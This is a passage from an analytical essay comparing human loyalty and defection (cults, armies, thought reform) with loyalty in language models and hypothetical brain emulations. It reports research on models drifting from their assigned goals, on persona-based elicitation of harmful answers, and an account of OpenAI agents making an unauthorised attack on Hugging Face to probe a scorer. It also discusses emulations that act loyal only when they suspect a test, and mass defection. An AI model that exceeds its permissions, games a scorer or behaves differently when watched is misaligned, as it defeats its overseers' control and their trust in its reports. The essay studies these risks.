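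Distance from the assistant along the axis correlated moderately with harmful answers to later questions, but a model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon and gave fewer harmful answers. When the researchers kept activations within the assistant's normal range, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to elicit them, and did no worse on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. They tested models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

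Menon and colleagues' second experiment tests the influence of company more closely. They let GPT-4o mini drift from its goal for 30 rounds, then gave another model the full record to continue. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal under pressure alone, continued the drift. Across all the stock-trading tests, only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted. In the earlier study, GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better when it continued a record begun by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that good company can also help, though most of these differences were not significant.

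A model's own earlier conduct could also influence it, without another agent present. In a further test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt partway through, so that a model had only its own past actions to imitate. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while a version of Claude that reasoned before answering usually switched to the new one. Because these models had only a record of past actions to follow, the influence is closer to what Burkett calls social proof than to the ties among the Wehrmacht soldiers in Shils and Janowitz's study, whose comrades fed them and would miss them. In a simulated emergency room, the inherited record mattered much more in some settings than in others.

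Outside such simulations, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together on an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face. It cautions that their motive "seemed primarily" to be understanding how an automated scorer worked, not stealing answers.

Isolation from fellow members, which weakens human allegiance, has no obvious counterpart in language models. Most conversations involve one model and one user, with no other assistants to reinforce the training, and the model still behaves as an assistant. Its training is stored in its weights, so it doesn't need the reinforcement that a human member gets from a congregation.

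### Leaving, remembering and retraining

A language model cannot resign, gradually stop attending a congregation or go to work for a competitor. It stays in service until its developer withdraws it, so its retention is not evidence of allegiance. A model that acts against its principal is more like an insider who misuses his access than a member who leaves, and researchers can detect this only in situations where the principal's interests conflict with somebody else's.

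Yisroel's doubts grew over years of reading, but a model normally starts each conversation from the same weights, with no memory of earlier ones. This changes when an operator stores notes or records for later use. Menon and colleagues' results suggest that drift could then pass from one session to the next. In this respect, a model with a long memory would be more like a person than the models in most of these experiments.

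The largest difference is that a developer can change a model's weights directly, without the arguments a deprogrammer needs, and can install the retrained version for every user at once. Control of the training process therefore matters more to a model's loyalty than anything its users say to it, which is why Kwon and colleagues urge companies to restrict even their own executives' access to that process. The developer can also keep the old weights and restore them exactly if the retraining turns out badly, whereas nobody could restore the earlier state of mind of the prisoners who came home from China.

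## Which triggers would carry over to copies of human minds

An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as its original did. If the prisoners who came home from China had been emulations, their families could have restored a version saved before the arrest. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two possible ways to make an emulation, either by gradually replacing the brain's parts or by scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. Nobody has copied a human mind either way, so claims about how a copy would behave rest on argument and cannot yet be tested by survey or experiment.

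The human evidence should apply to emulations more directly than to language models, because a faithful copy would start with its original's memories, habits and attachments. A copy of someone who would leave a movement over a bullying leader would leave for the same reason. In an interview with Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson says that programmers can write a program's desires into it, but emulations would inherit theirs from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans.

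The average leaver may still be a poor guide to the average emulation. Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports that Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected to Hanson that everything depends on which people get copied. A population copied from a few hundred unusual people could behave very differently from the people in any study of cults or armies.

### Loyalty to other copies and to the maker

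Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how copying could mass-produce loyalty:

1. Save an emulation with suitable motives. Every copy made from that saved state starts with the same loyalties.
2. Check those loyalties with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software.
3. Run as many copies as the work requires.
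4. Delete each copy after a short time and start a fresh one from the saved state, before experience can cause what he calls "ideological drift".

He uses the term "superorganism" for a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Some members might accept deletion because they think a person survives in anyone psychologically continuous with them, so losing a copy made that day is like forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as soldiers accept death for their country. Such a group could staff an entire army, civil service and police force with members who share its aims. They would be loyal to those aims, which might differ from their maker's.

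Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects members to trust their clan more than people now trust their families or identical twins. In passages quoted in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, the book adds that copies who openly disagree would probably come to see themselves as different people. Clans might therefore discourage open disagreement and dwell on early memories, which all members share. An employer would have reason to worry about this solidarity. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicts that emulation societies will be wary of clans that cooperate too strongly among themselves. The same problem appeared on a small scale in the squads at Fort Dix, where recruits who grew closer to one another thought worse of the army.

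Caplan (2016) expects the makers of copied minds to get loyalty by choosing whom to copy. They would decide which brains to scan and what circumstances the copies woke up in. He expects them to pick docile people and treat the copies as slaves, with little reason to fear an organised rebellion. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status* (Overcoming Bias) that slavery has been rare in history and that docility does not make workers especially productive today. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. That expectation protects the first volunteers only until the scan, because a maker who holds the file can then treat the copies differently.

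In *The Age of Em*, Hanson also argues that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. But he expects almost all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of the hardware. At the top of that range, an owner who paid only for the hardware would keep three-quarters of the wage as profit, which seems enough to tempt someone.

### What a maker could control

Thought reform produced one lasting convert among the twenty-five Western prisoners Lifton studied. A maker of emulations would need only one success, because he could put a thousand copies of the same person through different programmes, save the most loyal one and delete the rest. Shulman proposes experiments of this kind for job training and says similar methods could produce trusted motivations. On Schein's model, the convert would still need people around him to confirm his new attitudes, but a copy that runs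 for only one afternoon may not have time to lose those attitudes.

Rewriting the mind directly looks harder. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to make more than limited tweaks, and Shulman expects most alterations to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill. A maker would therefore have less control over changes to the mind than a developer who retrains a language model. Hanson also expects the first people scanned to be adults at the peak of their careers, so the maker would have missed the childhood years in which Nazi teaching had its most lasting effect.

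Information is easier to control. A maker could decide everything a copy read and, if a damaging fact got through, restore the version from the day before. The restored copy would lose the fact but keep whatever had made it receptive to it. An emulation of Yisroel, restored to the day before he began reading forbidden scholarship, would still remember the contradictions he had noticed at thirteen.

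A copy also needs some information to do its job, and some of it might come from other copies. Hanson expects emulations to watch older copies of themselves in the same work to see what their own lives will be like. If an older copy had become disillusioned, the younger one could hardly attribute its complaints to an enemy's prejudice, and might find the older copy as hard to dismiss as communists found Khrushchev. To prevent this, the maker would have to keep the two apart, but the younger copy might wonder why they were separated.

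A maker could also choose a copy's companions. Hanson expects teams in large labour markets to start and end together and to socialise mostly among themselves. Most of a copy's companions would be near-copies of itself or members of clans it had long worked with, and Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, reports that he therefore expects a more conformist society than ours. These teams would have the stable membership that the German army tried and failed to preserve on the Eastern Front. But each copy would also have ties that the maker had not chosen. It would remember its original's wife and children, and a message from them might affect it much as parents' radio appeals affected fighters in the Lord's Resistance Army.

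The maker could control a copy's rewards more completely than any commune controls its members'. He would set the copy's pay and surroundings and decide how long it ran. A copy that could not reach other hardware might stay however unhappy it was. Anyone else with spare hardware could give it somewhere to go. Hanson expects most emulations to fear that thieves will copy them and enslave or torture them, but a rival who can steal a mind can also offer it a better life.

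Hanson describes a further means of control that no human organisation has had. Emulations would agree to occasionally enter simulations that they couldn't tell from reality. A copy in an unusual situation would then suspect that it was in a simulation, and would behave especially loyally. Its choice would be much like that of an abducted fighter thinking of running, except that the danger is that the chance to defect is a test. If the copy would lose four times as much by failing a test as it would gain from a real defection, it should defect only if it is more than 80% sure that the chance is real. The maker can therefore deter it by staging a little over a fifth of such chances.

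But this deterrent spoils the tests in Shulman's second step, because a copy that suspects a situation is staged will pass whether or not it is loyal. The maker would learn only that the copy obeys when it thinks someone may be watching, and would have to observe the software to find out more.

### Giving copies time to change

Shulman's plan depends on deleting copies before they change. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that deleting them would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Their values may change along with their skills, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. He also points out that successful species and organisations have often enforced loyalty within a team or a firm, but with much less success across a nation.

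The disagreement is partly about which work matters. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, many on tasks that take them about an hour. Gradual disillusionment, which took years in Yisroel and Gordievsky, could hardly affect them. The copies that lived long enough to change would be those in jobs that require experience, such as managing others or running long projects, where a disloyal worker could also do the most harm.

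Speed makes this worse for a human owner. Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at a thousand times human speed. An owner who checked on it once a day would leave it alone for a thousand days of its own time, or 2.7 years. Beckford estimates that three-quarters of British recruits to the Unification Church left in less than half that time. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, compares emulated workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries.

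During that time, the usual human triggers would return. One copy would get a bad manager, another would fall in love with someone on a different team, and a third would learn the purpose of its work. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly. Makers could slow this divergence by giving every copy the same work and companions, but they would then lose the benefit of workers who knew different things.

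### Learning that someone engineered the loyalty

A copy might also discover that its maker had produced its loyalty on purpose. Philosophers have debated what a person in that position ought to think. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, define indoctrination mainly by its methods. Teachers who indoctrinate discourage critical questions, present accepting the belief as loyalty to a group, teach students to distrust anyone who disagrees, attach pride to belief and shame to doubt, and repeat the doctrine far more than learning requires.

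DiPaolo and Simpson argue that someone who learns he was probably indoctrinated should become less confident of what he was taught. In practice, indoctrination teaches more falsehoods than truths, and even a believer should accept this, since he thinks most rival groups using the same methods are wrong. If ten closed communities teach ten incompatible religions, at least nine are teaching something false. DiPaolo and Simpson compare learning that you were probably indoctrinated to learning that a surprising headline came from a satirical newspaper.

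The argument is weaker against loyalty than against doctrine. If ten makers each train their copies to think "my maker deserves my service", all ten claims could be true. And the feeling of loyalty is not a claim at all. If a man learns that his parents deliberately raised him to love his younger brother, that doesn't show that he should stop.

Other philosophers think the origin of a belief matters only indirectly. Roger White thinks people whose beliefs depend on their upbringing should be troubled by the fact that intelligent, well-informed people disagree with them. This would be especially troubling for a copy that its maker had selected as the most loyal from a thousand training runs. The other 999 copies would have the same intelligence, the same past and similar training, so it could not dismiss them as less able. Miriam Schoenfield and Adam Elga would have the copy ask whether its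 training had made it fall short of its own standards of reasoning. DiPaolo and Simpson doubt that this check helps much, because manipulation may already have damaged a person's ability to carry it out.

A copy might see good reason to doubt and still not change. Schoenfield (2022), in *Deferring to Doubt*, observes that people sometimes keep a belief even though they recognise that it looks unjustified once they set it aside. Many religious people know that they would hold another faith if they had grown up elsewhere, but few leave their faith for that reason.

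The maker could also prepare for the copy's discovery that its loyalty was designed. *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* defines indoctrination as teaching a doctrine that includes the idea that it is wrong to consider the alternatives seriously. A copy taught this would feel ashamed of wondering about its training. A more honest maker could explain the training to the original person and ask for his consent before the scan, so that the copy would remember agreeing and have nothing to discover. If the maker had lied, the copy would learn both that somebody had designed its loyalty and that the person it was loyal to had deceived it. People who leave such groups often complain that leaders deceived them, so the deceit may threaten the copy's loyalty more than the design does.

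### Defecting all at once

Suppose that an organisation employs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of defecting when a certain trigger occurs. On average 10 will defect. The chance that nobody does is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. The organisation can expect a few traitors and plan for them.

Now replace them with 1,000 identical copies that all face exactly the same trigger. The 1% now expresses uncertainty about how this one mind would react, and whatever one copy does, the others do too. There is a 99% chance that none defects and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is still 10, but there will never be 10 defectors. (If chance events inside each copy's software decided the matter separately, the copies would behave like the 1,000 people.)

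Divergence moves a population from the second case towards the first. Suppose the copies have split into groups, each so alike that its members act together, while different groups react independently:

| How the 1,000 copies are divided | Chance that none defects | Chance that at least half defect |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 groups of 100 | 90% | About 1 in 41 million |
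| 100 groups of 10 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1,000 separate individuals | 0.004% | Practically zero |

Even modest divergence between copies nearly eliminates the risk of losing half the workforce at once, but it makes losing at least one copy much more likely. The table understates the risk from triggers that act on what the copies still have in common. For example, copies that have spent ten years in different jobs might all react to news that the maker lied to their shared original before the scan. Divergence could also raise the 1% figure, because copies that live longer and meet more people have more occasions to defect.

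Shunning also protects an organisation by making it unsafe for a doubter to find out who agrees with him. An organisation of identical copies would lack this protection, because a copy that begins to doubt can infer, without asking, that every other copy with the same experiences doubts too. The copies would also share the same threshold for open dissent, in Kuran's sense, so a revolt would not have to spread from the boldest to the most cautious.

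Having identical copies makes it easier to test a known trigger. The maker can try it on one copy, and if that copy stays loyal, the others will too when they face the same thing. The danger comes from triggers the maker has not thought of, because an outsider who found a message that turned one copy could use it on all the others and on any fresh copies the maker started later.

Shulman suggests an arrangement that would reduce this risk, though he proposes it for enforcing treaties between rival states. Each inspection team would include copies of different originals, and every member would have an independent way to raise the alarm. If two originals each had a 1% chance of defecting and reacted independently, both would defect only once in 10,000 cases. But both would be human minds, so something that persuaded one might well persuade the other.
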